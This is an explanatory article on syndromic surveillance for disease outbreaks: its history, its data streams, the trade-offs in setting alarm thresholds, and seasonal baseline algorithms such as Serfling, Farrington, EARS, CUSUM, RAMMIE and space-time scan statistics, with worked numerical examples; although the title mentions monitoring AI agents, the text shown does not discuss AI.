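# Syndromic surveillance and the detection of rare outbreaks against seasonal noise: the public-health record and its lessons for monitoring AI agents

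## What is syndromic surveillance, and why was it built?

Syndromic surveillance is a way of looking for outbreaks of disease by counting signs of illness that appear before anyone has made a diagnosis. A health department might count the people who come to emergency departments each day with fever and cough, or the packets of diarrhoea medicine that pharmacies sell, and investigate when the number is much higher than usual for the time of year. A syndrome here is a group of symptoms that officials count together, whatever disease causes them. The standard one for tracking flu is influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning fever with cough or sore throat, which many other infections can also cause.

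The older kind of surveillance begins with a diagnosis. Health authorities keep a list of notifiable diseases, each with a case definition, and doctors and laboratories report the cases they find. In the United States the reports go to the local health department, then to the state, then to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004) calls this system the foundation of communicable-disease surveillance. Officials have typically recognised outbreaks when case reports accumulated or when an alert doctor or laboratory worker telephoned about a cluster.

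Case reports are trustworthy but slow because someone has to establish what the disease is. The patient has to see a doctor, who has to order the right test, and the laboratory has to run it. *Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) points out that staff then have to check the record against the case definition, validate it and send it on, which often takes days more.

Syndromic surveillance tracks indicators of disease instead of confirmed diagnoses. Buehler and colleagues give the example of a laboratory, where a confirmed positive result is a traditional case report but a count of test requests is syndromic data, because it rises when doctors suspect a disease, whatever the results. The name has stuck even though some of the indicators, such as drug sales and school absences, are not syndromes.

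*Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the order of events that the method assumes. People who catch a disease first develop symptoms, then stay home from work or school, try to treat themselves with something from the pharmacy, and eventually see a doctor with complaints that could have many causes. The formal diagnosis and the report to the health department come days later. A department that counts absences, pharmacy sales or doctor visits should therefore detect an outbreak earlier than one that counts diagnoses.

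How much earlier syndromic surveillance can detect an outbreak depends on much more than the patient. Buehler and colleagues divide the time from exposure to public-health intervention into ten milestones, and only the first three (exposure, symptoms, and the behaviour that follows symptoms) concern the sick person. After that, a business or hospital records the behaviour, then processes and transmits the record. Software sorts and analyses the data and raises an alarm, and people decide whether to investigate and then whether to act. A shop till may record a sale instantly, but if the chain sends its records only once a week, most of the time gained is lost.

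How much a few days' warning helps also depends on the disease. In an example from Issues in Science and Technology, 24 people catch a contagious disease such as smallpox and infect 72 more, who fall ill about ten days later. Officials who step in even on day 10 can prevent some or all of that second wave. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so by the time a system could detect a release, everyone who is going to fall ill has already breathed in the spores. A warning then helps only if officials can find those people quickly and treat them effectively.

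### Milwaukee, 1993

The outbreak that inspired syndromic surveillance began in the spring of 1993, when the intestinal parasite *Cryptosporidium* passed through the filters of one of Milwaukee's two water-treatment plants. The plant's treated water was markedly cloudier than normal from 23 March until the city shut the plant on 9 April. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) used a telephone survey of randomly chosen numbers in Milwaukee and four surrounding counties to estimate that 403,000 people had watery diarrhoea because of the outbreak. Half of the patients were ill for nine days or longer.

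Ordinary surveillance missed this almost completely. Doctors rarely tested for *Cryptosporidium* and had no duty to report it. According to Foldy's *Linking Better Surveillance to Better Outcomes*, an account from the city's health department, officials recognised the outbreak only after reports of shortages of diarrhoea medicine and of the culture media that laboratories use to test stool samples. The water had turned cloudy ten days before the first reported symptoms, and various agencies held records of customer complaints and of absences from work and school, but nobody had combined this information.

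According to Issues in Science and Technology, investigators later found that sales of antidiarrhoeal medicines had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. The argument was that thousands of people might have escaped infection if someone had been monitoring the sales.

That argument did a lot to sell the method, but the evidence for it is thinner than one would expect. *Prediction of gastrointestinal disease with over-the-counter diarrheal remedy sales records* (Kirian and Weintraub, 2010) reviews the record. An early and influential report covered a single pharmacy, where sales ran at 17 to 20 times the previous year's level. A later review of the data that officials could have used during the outbreak found that few pharmacies responded to requests and that their figures were not timely. There is little doubt that sales rose. *Monitoring Over-The-Counter Medication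 Sales for Early Detection of Disease Outbreaks* (Das, Metzger and colleagues) notes that newspapers reported at the time that local pharmacies had sold out. It is much less clear that a health department in 1993 could have had the numbers soon enough to act on them.

### New York, England and BioSense

New York City set up its first syndromic systems in 1995 to watch for illness from contaminated drinking water. They tracked diarrhoea in nursing homes, stool samples sent to laboratories, and pharmacy sales, according to *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems* by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues. In 1998 the health department added ambulance calls. Dispatchers were already sorting about a million calls a year into 52 types, and the department treated four of them, such as "difficulty breathing", as influenza-like illness. After the attack on the World Trade Center in September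 2001, staff began collecting emergency department complaints by hand. This was too laborious to keep up, so an electronic system replaced it in November.

Syndromic surveillance in England began in the late 1990s, when the National Health Service (NHS) was piloting a telephone advice line, NHS Direct. Two public-health officials in the West Midlands wondered whether its calls could show the arrival of flu sooner than laboratory reports did. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes how the line faxed a weekly sheet with the number of calls about "cold or flu" and a few other complaints, and someone typed the numbers into a spreadsheet. The calls did rise before the laboratory reports. Money was scarce at first. The system expanded most for the 2012 London Olympics, when the government's health agency added data from emergency departments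 and out-of-hours family doctors.

In the United States, fear of bioterrorism drove the funding. Unlike a bombing, the release of a pathogen may go unnoticed until people start falling ill, so early detection looked especially valuable. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 made the threat concrete. Congress passed a bioterrorism law in 2002, and in 2003 CDC launched BioSense, a national programme that began with data such as visits to military and veterans' clinics. Within a year or so, nearly every state and large city had a system or was planning one. Hardly anyone had seriously tested whether the systems could deliver the early warning that justified them, according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology at the time. Critics faulted BioSense for its cost and its limited use to local officials, and CDC later rebuilt it around data from state and local health departments.

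The National Syndromic Surveillance Program, which runs on the BioSense Platform, now includes 85% of US emergency departments and more than 7,500 health-care facilities of all kinds, across all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Guam, according to CDC's *About NSSP*. Data on a visit are available for analysis within 24 hours. CDC's *PHDS Progress Highlights* reports that at least 90% of emergency departments take part in 38 states.

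England's service, now part of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), analyses more than 200,000 patient contacts each working day and tracks over 140 indicators through six national systems, according to Elliot and colleagues. UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance summary* (2026) shows that its weekly bulletins for late summer 2026 covered family doctors, emergency departments, ambulances, and calls and online assessments by NHS 111, the successor to NHS Direct.

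### What each data stream captures and misses

A data stream is one series of counts, such as the daily number of visits for vomiting in one city. Each stream counts people at a particular point in an illness and misses anyone who never reaches that point or reaches it somewhere else.

- Emergency department visits are the mainstay. The record is electronic within hours of arrival and includes age, sex and home area, and investigators can go back to the hospital and ask about the patients. But adults with a stomach bug or mild cough usually do not go to an emergency department. In New York the system also missed an outbreak among schoolchildren because they went to a hospital that was not sending data.
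- Ambulance calls come in continuously and cover a whole city. They overrepresent the old and the seriously ill.
- Pharmacy sales capture people who treat themselves and may never see a doctor. They also capture stockpiling, discounts and hay fever, and nobody can interview the buyers.
- Absences from work and school should come early in the sequence. A spell of pleasant spring weather can produce them too, and New York's data on workers came from a single employer with about 15,000 staff.
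- Telephone and online advice services reach people who are deciding whether to seek care. Their counts depend on how the service operates, and when NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct in 2013 the English team had to adjust its statistical baselines.
- Family doctors' consultations, which England uses heavily, reach milder illness than hospitals do, and the doctor has already recorded a clinical code. They depend on people getting an appointment.
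- Search queries and voluntary symptom reports come straight from the public, with no clinic in between. People search and report for reasons other than being ill, a weakness that matters a great deal in the case of Google Flu Trends.

Pharmacy sales do not always rise before emergency visits, although they are expected to. Getsova and Rangelova cite studies in which sales of respiratory remedies rose two to seven days earlier, but Das and colleagues found no consistent lead in New York. When flu arrived there in the 2004–05 season, the emergency department system signalled it in late November, and the first run of pharmacy signals began six days later.

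### One emergency visit

*Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes the city's system in enough detail to follow a single patient through it. Suppose a 40-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department on a Tuesday evening, feverish and struggling for breath. Before a doctor sees her, a staff member types "SOB, FEVER" (SOB stands for shortness of breath) into a free-text box for the chief complaint, the short reason for her visit.

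After midnight the hospital compiles a file of all Tuesday's visits. Her visit takes up one line, which lists the date and time, her age, sex, home zip code and complaint, but not her name. On Wednesday morning an analyst at the health department collects the files, checks them, and calls any hospital whose file has not arrived by ten o'clock.

A program then searches each complaint for strings of letters that belong to a syndrome, including common misspellings and abbreviations. Hers matches two syndromes, respiratory and fever. Each visit may count only once, so the program applies a fixed ranking: common cold, sepsis or dead on arrival, respiratory, diarrhoea, fever, rash, asthma, vomiting, other. Respiratory ranks above fever, so her visit counts as respiratory. If her complaint had also included "stuffy nose", the program would have counted the visit under common cold instead. The designers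 ranked common cold first to keep ordinary colds from swamping the respiratory count.

Because she is over 12, the department includes her visit in the respiratory count it tests every day for signs of an attack. Children have so many fevers and coughs that including them would set off too many false alarms. The program adds up the city's respiratory visits and compares them with all other visits. The analyst usually has the result by one in the afternoon, less than a day after the patient walked in.

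The sorting is crude. In the system's first year, about 4% of records had a blank or useless complaint, such as "EVAL", and the program sometimes counted "denies fever" as fever. Such errors matter less for a count than for a diagnosis, because an outbreak still appears as a rise if the program misses roughly the same share of patients every day. A change in how a hospital's staff write complaints is a bigger problem, because it can change the count when nobody's health has changed.

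### Four measures and the conflict between them

An alarm goes off when a count crosses a statistical threshold that the health department sets. The table uses invented numbers to compare a low and a high threshold on the same data stream, over a period with five outbreaks and 1,000 outbreak-free days.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks that set off an alarm | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
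| False alarms on outbreak-free days | 36 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 4 of 40 = 10% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| Typical delay before the alarm | 2 days | 5 days |

Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that set off an alarm. Specificity is the share of outbreak-free days with no alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to a real outbreak, and it is the measure that most directly affects the person who answers the alarm. Timeliness is how soon the alarm sounds after an outbreak starts.

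A system can have excellent specificity and still produce mostly false alarms, because outbreak-free days vastly outnumber outbreaks. An article in Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of one system in each of the roughly 3,000 US counties, each sounding a false alarm only once in a thousand days. The country would still have about three false alarms every day.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but small outbreaks then never reach it, and growing outbreaks take longer to do so. The department could instead judge a week's data at a time, which smooths out chance variation and makes it easier to tell an outbreak from a busy Monday, but this means waiting a week. New York chose to look at the last one, two or three days, knowing that this would make it harder to detect outbreaks that build over a week or more.

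All of these figures depend on knowing which outbreaks were real, which is partly a matter of judgement. Buehler and colleagues say that a statistical excess is not enough to define an outbreak. In practice, a change in a disease counts as an outbreak when the local health authority decides it warrants attention. That decision depends on how severe the disease is, whether anything can be done about it and how worried people already are, so two cities with identical data could report different sensitivities.

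The only real way around the conflict is to know in advance what to look for. Fever with a rash is rare, so a handful of extra cases stands out, and the combination suggests the early stages of smallpox. A system tuned to that pair could use a low threshold and still raise few false alarms. It would not help detect an attack with a pathogen that causes other symptoms.

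## How does a system decide that a count is too high for the season?

The simplest alarm rule uses one threshold for the whole year, set at the average daily count plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day lies from the average. The health department investigates any day with a count above the threshold.

Setting the threshold at three standard deviations above the average works badly for any illness with a strong season. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) reports daily visits for influenza-like illness at New York's emergency departments in 2010 and 2011. Visits ranged from 51 to 555 a day and averaged 187, with a standard deviation of 87, so the threshold would be 187 + 3 × 87 = 448. If a normal summer day had 100 visits (an assumed figure), an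 outbreak would have to bring in about 350 extra patients in a single day to set off an alarm, while a bad week of ordinary winter flu could set one off on its own. The season raises the threshold because winter counts pull up the average and the gap between winter and summer increases the standard deviation.

Some programmes use the same threshold all year. According to *Establishment of Outbreak Thresholds for Hepatitis A in South Africa*, researchers there tried a baseline that changed with the month but found it harder to interpret, so they went back to the yearly mean plus two or three standard deviations. That simplicity is useful when a disease has a weak seasonal pattern, but it doesn't justify a fixed threshold for flu, which is strongly seasonal.

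The alternative is to calculate an expected count for each day or week, then test whether the actual count exceeds it by more than chance would explain. In *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, Texier, Alldoji and colleagues (2019) report more than 120 published detection algorithms and no consensus on which is best. The main families of algorithms differ mostly in which past days they use to calculate the expected count.

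### Fitting a wave to the year

The oldest family is Serfling regression, named after the statistician whose 1963 work gave the first statistical estimates of deaths from flu. In its basic form, the expected count in week t is

a + b·t + c·sin(2πt/52) + d·cos(2πt/52)

The first two terms form a straight line that lets the baseline rise or fall over the years. The sine and cosine terms add up to one smooth wave per year, and the coefficients c and d determine the wave's height and the week it peaks.

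As an invented example, suppose the curve fitted to flu-like illness has a level of 190 visits a day and a wave that adds 90 in mid-January and subtracts 90 in mid-July. Ordinary days scatter around this curve with a standard deviation of 20. An alarm threshold three standard deviations above the curve would be 340 visits in January but only 160 in July. A July outbreak would now need about 60 extra visits to set off an alarm, instead of 350.

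Serfling's choice of data was unusual. According to *Impact of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza on Emergency Department Visits*, he fitted the wave only to periods when flu was not circulating, extended it through the winter, and attributed everything above it to flu. *Pandemic Paradox*, a study of flu deaths by age, fits its version to data from May to October and replaces the straight line with a more flexible curve.

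The baseline therefore depends on how someone decides when flu is absent. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*, which covers American deaths from 1959 to 2016, got its best fit by defining summer as June to September. It warns that a different definition would change the height of the baseline and so the number of deaths attributed to flu. The method can even produce a negative number of flu deaths. *Estimating Influenza Deaths in Canada, 1992–2009* raises the concern that the excess above the baseline includes deaths from other winter viruses.

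Serfling regression is still used. *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data* applies it to ten years of hospital records from Ecuador and identifies 50 epidemic weeks out of 522.

A Serfling baseline describes a winter without flu, so the ordinary flu season rises above it every year. Officials can use it to measure the toll of flu or declare that the season has begun, but to tell whether something else is spreading in January, they need a baseline that includes a normal flu season.

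### Comparing with the same weeks of earlier years

The direct way to account for a normal flu season is to compare the current count with counts from the same time in previous years. The historical limits method is a simple way to do this. Pelecanos, Ryan and Gatton (2010), in *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data*, applied it to Ross River virus, a strongly seasonal mosquito-borne infection in Australia. For each week, they took the counts from the same week, the week before and the week after in each of the past five years. The method raises an alarm if the current count is more than two standard deviations above the mean of these 15 counts.

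But past years contain outbreaks too. An old outbreak raises the mean and, even more, the standard deviation, so the next one has to be larger to set off an alarm. This problem, called baseline contamination, can be serious. In the data used in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008), doctors and laboratories in Western Australia reported an average of 1.53 cases a day over nearly 14 years, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 13.76. Outside the periods that two epidemiologists had labelled as outbreaks, the mean was 0.26 and the variance 0.31. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is about 13 cases a day with the outbreaks included and about 2 without them. The outbreaks the epidemiologists identified had between 2 and 4 cases on their first day.

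Nobody can label every past outbreak by hand in thousands of series, so the Farrington method does something similar automatically. England uses an improved version, Farrington Flexible, for weekly reports of laboratory-confirmed infections. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, set out the model:

log(expected count in week t) = θ + β·t + δ

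Here θ is the overall level and β a long-term trend. The term δ takes one of ten values, depending on the part of the year, and the current week is grouped with comparable weeks in earlier years. The seasonal pattern can therefore have any shape that ten steps can describe, rather than having to follow a smooth wave. The program usually fits the model to the most recent five years.

The program then measures how far each past week's count lay above the fitted line. If the standardised distance is more than 2.58, which chance alone would rarely produce, it gives that week less weight and fits the model again. Past outbreaks then still affect the estimate of a normal count, but less than they did.

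To judge the current week, the program calculates an upper limit U that ordinary variation should rarely exceed, and from it an exceedance score:

X = (actual count − expected count) / (U − expected count)

A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm. If the expected count is 20, the upper limit is 32 and the reported count is 35, the score is (35 − 20)/(32 − 20), or 1.25. The score puts common and rare infections on the same scale, which helps anyone who has to review a long list of them.

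### Using only the last few days

A new system has no data from earlier years for comparison. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) explains that before 2001 most detection methods needed at least five years of data. After the anthrax letters, health departments wanted a method they could use immediately, and CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) could start with a week of data.

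EARS has three main rules, C1, C2 and C3. C1 takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above that mean. C2 does the same but leaves a gap of two days before today:

C2(t) = (count on day t − mean of days t−9 to t−3) / (standard deviation of the same seven days)

An outbreak may already be two or three days old, and the gap, or guard band, keeps those first days out of the baseline. C1 has no gap, so they enter its baseline and make today's count look less unusual. C3 also uses the gap. It takes the C2 values for today and the two days before, subtracts 1 from each, adds up the results that are above zero, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 2. *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* gives the rules' nicknames as "mild", "medium" and "ultra", in order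 of increasing sensitivity.

None of the three contains a term for the season. They do not need one, since a baseline only a few days old rises in autumn and falls in spring along with the counts. The drawback is that it also rises with a slow outbreak.

Seven days also give little data for estimating a standard deviation. If a rare syndrome has the same count every day that week, the standard deviation is zero, and a single extra patient would trigger an alert. EARS therefore sets a minimum standard deviation. Mathes and colleagues raised this minimum from 0.2 to 1 and adjusted the counts for the total number of emergency visits.

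### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control, where a machine may drift out of adjustment by an amount too small to notice on any one day. The method keeps a running total:

S(t) = max[0, S(t−1) + Y(t) − μ − k]

Y(t) is today's count and μ is the expected count. The allowance k is the daily excess that the method treats as ordinary, and only the excess beyond k adds to the total, S. Without the "max", S would fall below zero in a quiet fortnight, and a later outbreak would first have to make up the shortfall. The system raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

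The formula accounts for the season only if μ does. When Pelecanos and colleagues ran one version of CUSUM on raw Ross River counts with a standard setting, it signalled at the start of every transmission season. They then adjusted each week's count for the usual level in that week of the year, but this version produced many short signals.

To deal with the problem, Mathes and colleagues first fitted a regression to the previous eight weeks of counts, with terms for trend, day of the week and holidays. They then ran CUSUM on the residuals, the differences between the actual counts and those the regression predicted, with μ set to zero and k to 0.5.

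### A sudden jump and a slow rise

An invented example shows how C2 and CUSUM differ. A city has 110, 90, 110, 90, 110, 90, 100, 110 and 90 visits on the nine days before day 1. Any seven consecutive counts have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Over the next ten days, the counts either stay normal except for a jump to 132 on day 6, or rise by four visits a day.

C2 recalculates its baseline every day. CUSUM keeps the expected count at 100 and measures each day's excess in standard deviations of 10 visits. It uses k = 1.04 and h = 2.26, settings used in *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2018).

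| Day | Jump: visits | C2 | CUSUM | Slow rise: visits | C2 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1.00 | 0 | 104 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | −1.00 | 0 | 108 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 1.00 | 0 | 112 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 90 | −1.00 | 0 | 116 | 1.83 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 2.09 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 132 | 3.20 (alarm) | 2.16 | 124 | 2.42 | 3.04 (alarm) |
| 7 | 90 | −1.00 | 0.12 | 128 | 2.57 | 4.80 (alarm) |
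| 8 | 110 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 132 | 2.41 | 6.96 (alarm) |
| 9 | 90 | −0.84 | 0 | 136 | 2.24 | 9.52 (alarm) |
| 10 | 110 | 0.44 | 0 | 140 | 2.78 | 12.48 (alarm) |

On the day of the jump, C2 is (132 − 100)/10 = 3.2, which is above its threshold of 3. CUSUM starts from zero and reaches 3.2 − 1.04 = 2.16, just short of its threshold, and the quiet days that follow return the total to zero. A jump to 134 would have set off both.

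In the slow rise, no single day is far above the days just before it. By day 6 the C2 baseline already includes the first three days of the rise, so its mean has gone up to 102 and C2 is only 2.42. CUSUM carries over 1.68 from the day before, adds 2.4 − 1.04, and reaches 3.04. A fixed threshold of 130 visits would have raised an alarm two days later, on day 8.

C2 stays below its alarm threshold as the rise continues. From day 10 all seven baseline days lie on the slope, and if the rise is perfectly straight, C2 stays at 2.78 however steep it is. This is because a steeper slope increases the standard deviation in the same proportion as the excess. Without the guard band the value would be 1.85. Real counts are noisier, so chance would sometimes push C2 over the threshold. C3, which adds up three days, gives an alarm on day 5.

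The jump also contaminates the baseline. By day 9, the count of 132 has entered the C2 window and the standard deviation has risen from 10 to nearly 16. The threshold is now about 150 visits instead of 130, so a second jump as large as the first would not trigger an alert.

CUSUM's success on the slow rise doesn't make it the better rule, because the calculation relied on an assumption that 100 remained the right expectation for all ten days. An ordinary flu season might also start with a rise of four visits a day. A system with a fixed expectation sounds an alarm in both cases, while one with a short baseline may miss both.

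### Forecasting from recent and older days

Holt-Winters smoothing is a compromise between relying on recent counts and relying on a long history. It forecasts the next count as the sum of a current level, a trend and a repeating pattern, and updates all three with each new count. Analysts choose how quickly each part changes by giving it a weight between 0 and 1.

In New York the best fit had a weight of 0.55 for the level, 0.0001 for the trend and 0.05 for the repeating pattern. A weight of 0.55 means the new level is 55% the latest count (with the repeating pattern removed) and 45% what the method expected beforehand, so about 96% of the level comes from the last four days. With a weight of only 0.05, the repeating pattern changes so slowly that one odd week hardly affects it.

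Holt-Winters did best among the citywide methods that Mathes and colleagues tested. It is suited to sudden changes, but because it adjusts quickly, it can miss a gradual rise. If visits rise by four each day, the forecast soon trails the count by about seven, which is well within ordinary variation.

### Weekdays and bank holidays

Weekly patterns can be as strong as seasonal ones. UKHSA's *Remote Health Advice Syndromic Surveillance System Bulletin (England)* (2025) reports that the NHS 111 telephone line assessed 51,745 calls on the Thursday of the last week of November 2025 and 78,903 on the Saturday. Saturday's count was about 50% higher because family doctors' surgeries were closed, not because that many more people had fallen ill.

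A seven-day baseline always contains one of each day of the week, so its mean is about right, but the weekend inflates the standard deviation. If every week looked like that one, the alarm threshold, set at three standard deviations above the mean, would be about 92,000 calls. A Wednesday, with about 50,500, would need more than 41,000 extra calls to set off an alarm. The same rule applied to only the five weekdays gives a threshold of about 60,400. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* describes a variant of EARS called W2, which for this reason keeps separate series for weekdays and for weekends and holidays.

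The weekly pattern differs between services, so the same correction won't work for all of them. According to Noufaily and colleagues, family doctors in England are busiest on Mondays, with a smaller peak on Fridays, and record nothing at weekends. Out-of-hours doctors get almost double their weekday volume at weekends, while emergency departments vary much less.

A public holiday affects counts much as a Sunday does, but it can fall on any weekday. In their simulations, the researchers set family doctors' counts to zero on the holiday, multiplied the next working day's counts by 1.5, and doubled the holiday counts for services that stay open. A program without this information would report an outbreak after every long weekend. When out-of-hours contacts rose over the August 2026 bank holiday, UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance summary* noted that this was the usual pattern.

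### England's two kinds of alarm

The English service built its own method, RAMMIE, to handle all of this in one model. The name stands for "rising activity, multi-level mixed effects, indicator emphasis". Morbey (2016), in *Beyond aberration detection*, a presentation by the service's statistician, gives the equation, which in words is

log(expected count) = log(total activity) + constant + calendar effects + regional effect + local effect

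The model includes the total because the number of clinics sending data changes from day to day. If a fifth of them fail to report, the expected count also drops by a fifth, so the missing data does not hide an outbreak or create the appearance of one. The calendar effects are the day of the week, the month and public holidays. The team also adds terms for known disruptions, such as the introduction of a rotavirus vaccine in July 2013, after which older counts of stomach illness were no longer a fair comparison. The regional and local effects allow each area its own usual level without modelling it separately, which helps where daily counts are very small. The team refits each model every eight weeks.

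Morbey emphasizes that every variable in the model is predictable in advance. Adding weather or the amount of flu in circulation might improve the fit, but a model that already accounted for flu could not raise an alarm about it.

RAMMIE compares each day's count with two thresholds. A *historical* alarm means activity is unusually high for the time of year, and a *spike* alarm means it has risen significantly over the past two weeks. *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data*, which used the method on air pollution in London and Paris, based the historical threshold on the previous two years and the spike threshold on the previous two weeks.

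A system needs two alarms because a count can be too high for the season in two ways, and often only one applies. The count can be above the usual level for the date, which triggers a historical alarm, or above the level of the days just before, which triggers a spike alarm. In a bad winter, flu-like illness may stay above its usual level for six weeks and trigger the historical alarm every day, long after everyone knows about it. In October, a normal rise in winter viruses may trigger the spike alarm although the level is ordinary for the date. On 28 August 2026, out-of-hours doctors recorded a sharp one-day rise in flu-like illness, mostly among people over 65 in one region. UKHSA thought a small local outbreak was likely, perhaps in a care home. Only a comparison with the days just before would be good at detecting an event like that.

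The original model has no term for long-term trends. Noufaily and colleagues found that it could give many more false alarms in simulated series with a rising trend, and recommended adding a trend term. They also raise the more basic question of what to model and what to detect. Hay fever and flu come every year, but their timing and size vary. Including them in the baseline keeps the system from flagging them, but leaving them out causes alarms every year.

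### Clusters on a map

All these methods use a single count for a whole city or region. An outbreak in one neighbourhood can be too small to notice in a citywide count, but testing every neighbourhood and every group of adjacent ones means thousands of tests a day, some of which will look alarming by chance.

The scan statistic was designed for this problem. In *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005) describe the version they developed with New York's health department. The program draws circles on the map around 446 points, from a single zip code up to a radius of five kilometres, and for each circle considers periods covering the last one to seven days. Each combination of circle and period is a cylinder, with the area as its base and the number of days as its height.

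For every cylinder the program needs an expected count. It takes each zip code's share of all cases over the last 30 days and multiplies it by the city's total for the day. If a zip code usually has 2% of the city's fever visits and the city has 300 today, the program expects 6. It then scores the cylinder:

score = (c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c)

Here c is the number of cases in the cylinder, μ is the number expected there, and C is the total number of cases in the data. Among cylinders with more cases than expected, the one with the highest score is the most likely outbreak.

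Some cylinder will have the highest score even when there is no outbreak. To test whether that score could be due to chance, the program randomly shuffles the dates among the cases, leaving each case's location and each day's total unchanged. It repeats this 999 times and records the highest score from each shuffle. If the real score ranks Rth among all 1,000 scores (the real one and the 999 from shuffles), the probability of a score at least that high by chance is p = R/1,000. Because the program searches every cylinder in each shuffle, this probability already accounts for the number of cylinders tested.

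An analyst deciding what to do about one morning's alarm may find a probability hard to use. The *recurrence interval* converts the probability, p, into a waiting time, which is 1/p days for a system that runs once a day. At p = 0.05, chance alone would produce such an alarm every 20 days on average.

On 28 November 2003, the program found a seven-day cluster of fever and flu visits at hospitals in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, with a recurrence interval of 2.7 years. That was the longest interval it could report, because with 999 shuffles the smallest possible p is 0.001, which corresponds to 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. The real cluster was stronger than every shuffled one, so the test could not show how much rarer it was. For a test on past data, the researchers ran 9,999 shuffles, which let them rate a diarrhoea cluster of February 2002 (63 visits in two days, where they expected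 34.7) at once in 5.5 years.

The interval also applies to only one analysis. New York was running the method on three syndromes, each by hospital and by home address, or six analyses a day. If these were independent, a "once in 2.7 years" cluster would appear by chance in one of them about every five and a half months.

The November cluster was almost certainly not chance, because strong signals appeared in the same area on each of the next two days. But it came 12 days into a citywide rise in fever and flu, at the start of an unusually early flu season, so it located flu activity that other methods could already have found.

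The season has no effect on this method, because the expected counts are calculated using the city's total for the day. If visits double everywhere, the expected counts double too, and no cylinder looks unusual. The method therefore cannot detect an outbreak that begins all over the city at once, and Kulldorff and colleagues present it as a complement to citywide counts.

Weekday habits can still cause false signals if they differ from place to place. A pharmacy that is the only one open on Sundays would trigger a signal every Sunday. The researchers dealt with this by shuffling Mondays only with other Mondays, and so on through the week. They also tried using each zip code's count from seven days earlier as the expected count. This flagged at least one statistically significant outbreak on every one of 365 days, because the test treated last week's count as exact when it was partly due to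 chance.

### Baselines after COVID-19

Every method that looks back several years now has the pandemic in its baseline. *A "Pandemic-Proof" Methodology for Outbreak Detection Adapted From COVID-19's Impact on Notifications* (van Deursen, Raven and colleagues, 2025) examined Dutch reports of 25 notifiable diseases. These are diagnosed cases, not syndromes, but the thresholds depend on past counts in the same way. Reports of ten of the diseases fell significantly. Malaria reports dropped to 17% of their earlier rate in 2020 and had largely recovered by 2022. Whooping cough reports dropped to 10% of their earlier rate in 2020 and 1% in 2021, and were still at about a third between September 2022 and the end of 2023.

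The existing safeguards correct only for past counts that were unusually high, so they still give full weight to a year with almost no cases. Farrington Flexible gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts. The Dutch threshold uses the average of the same month and its two neighbours over five years, and resets any past outbreak to that average.

Years with few or no cases can lower the threshold and cause false alarms, but they can also raise it. Suppose the past five years had 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0 cases. The mean falls to 80, but the standard deviation is about 45, so a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean is near 170. In the Dutch data, the thresholds were wrong in both directions. Correcting for the pandemic generally raised the threshold for measles, mumps and hepatitis A, but lowered it at some points for whooping cough, by as much as 200 cases a month.

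van Deursen and colleagues tried three corrections. One treats the affected months as missing. Another fills them with the same month's count from the last year before the pandemic, and another with that month's average over several earlier years. Each applies only for as long as the particular disease was affected, so malaria needs a correction for ten months of 2020 and whooping cough for much longer. The choice among the three made little difference to the thresholds. Compared with no correction, the number of alarms up to the end of 2023 changed only for malaria and mumps. The researchers expect larger effects between 2025 and 2027, as the distorted years make up more of the five-year window, and they have not yet tested whether the corrected alarms are more useful to the people who receive them.

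UKHSA's *Weekly all-cause mortality surveillance* (2026) takes the simplest approach, using five baseline years and leaving out March 2020 to March 2022. In Brazil, the pandemic disrupted clinic records so badly that *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* used C1 and C2, which have baselines of 8 and 12 weeks. Baselines that short recover from any disruption within a few months, but they cannot show whether a dengue season is worse than last year's.

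## How large must an outbreak be before a system detects it?

A health department can measure how often a system raises false alarms by running it on old data from quiet periods. Measuring how many outbreaks the system would miss requires data from outbreaks, and the kind the department most wants to catch have hardly ever happened. In *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, Mandl, Reis and Cassa cite two anthrax releases: the 1979 accident at a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. Neither left data in the form that a syndromic system uses.

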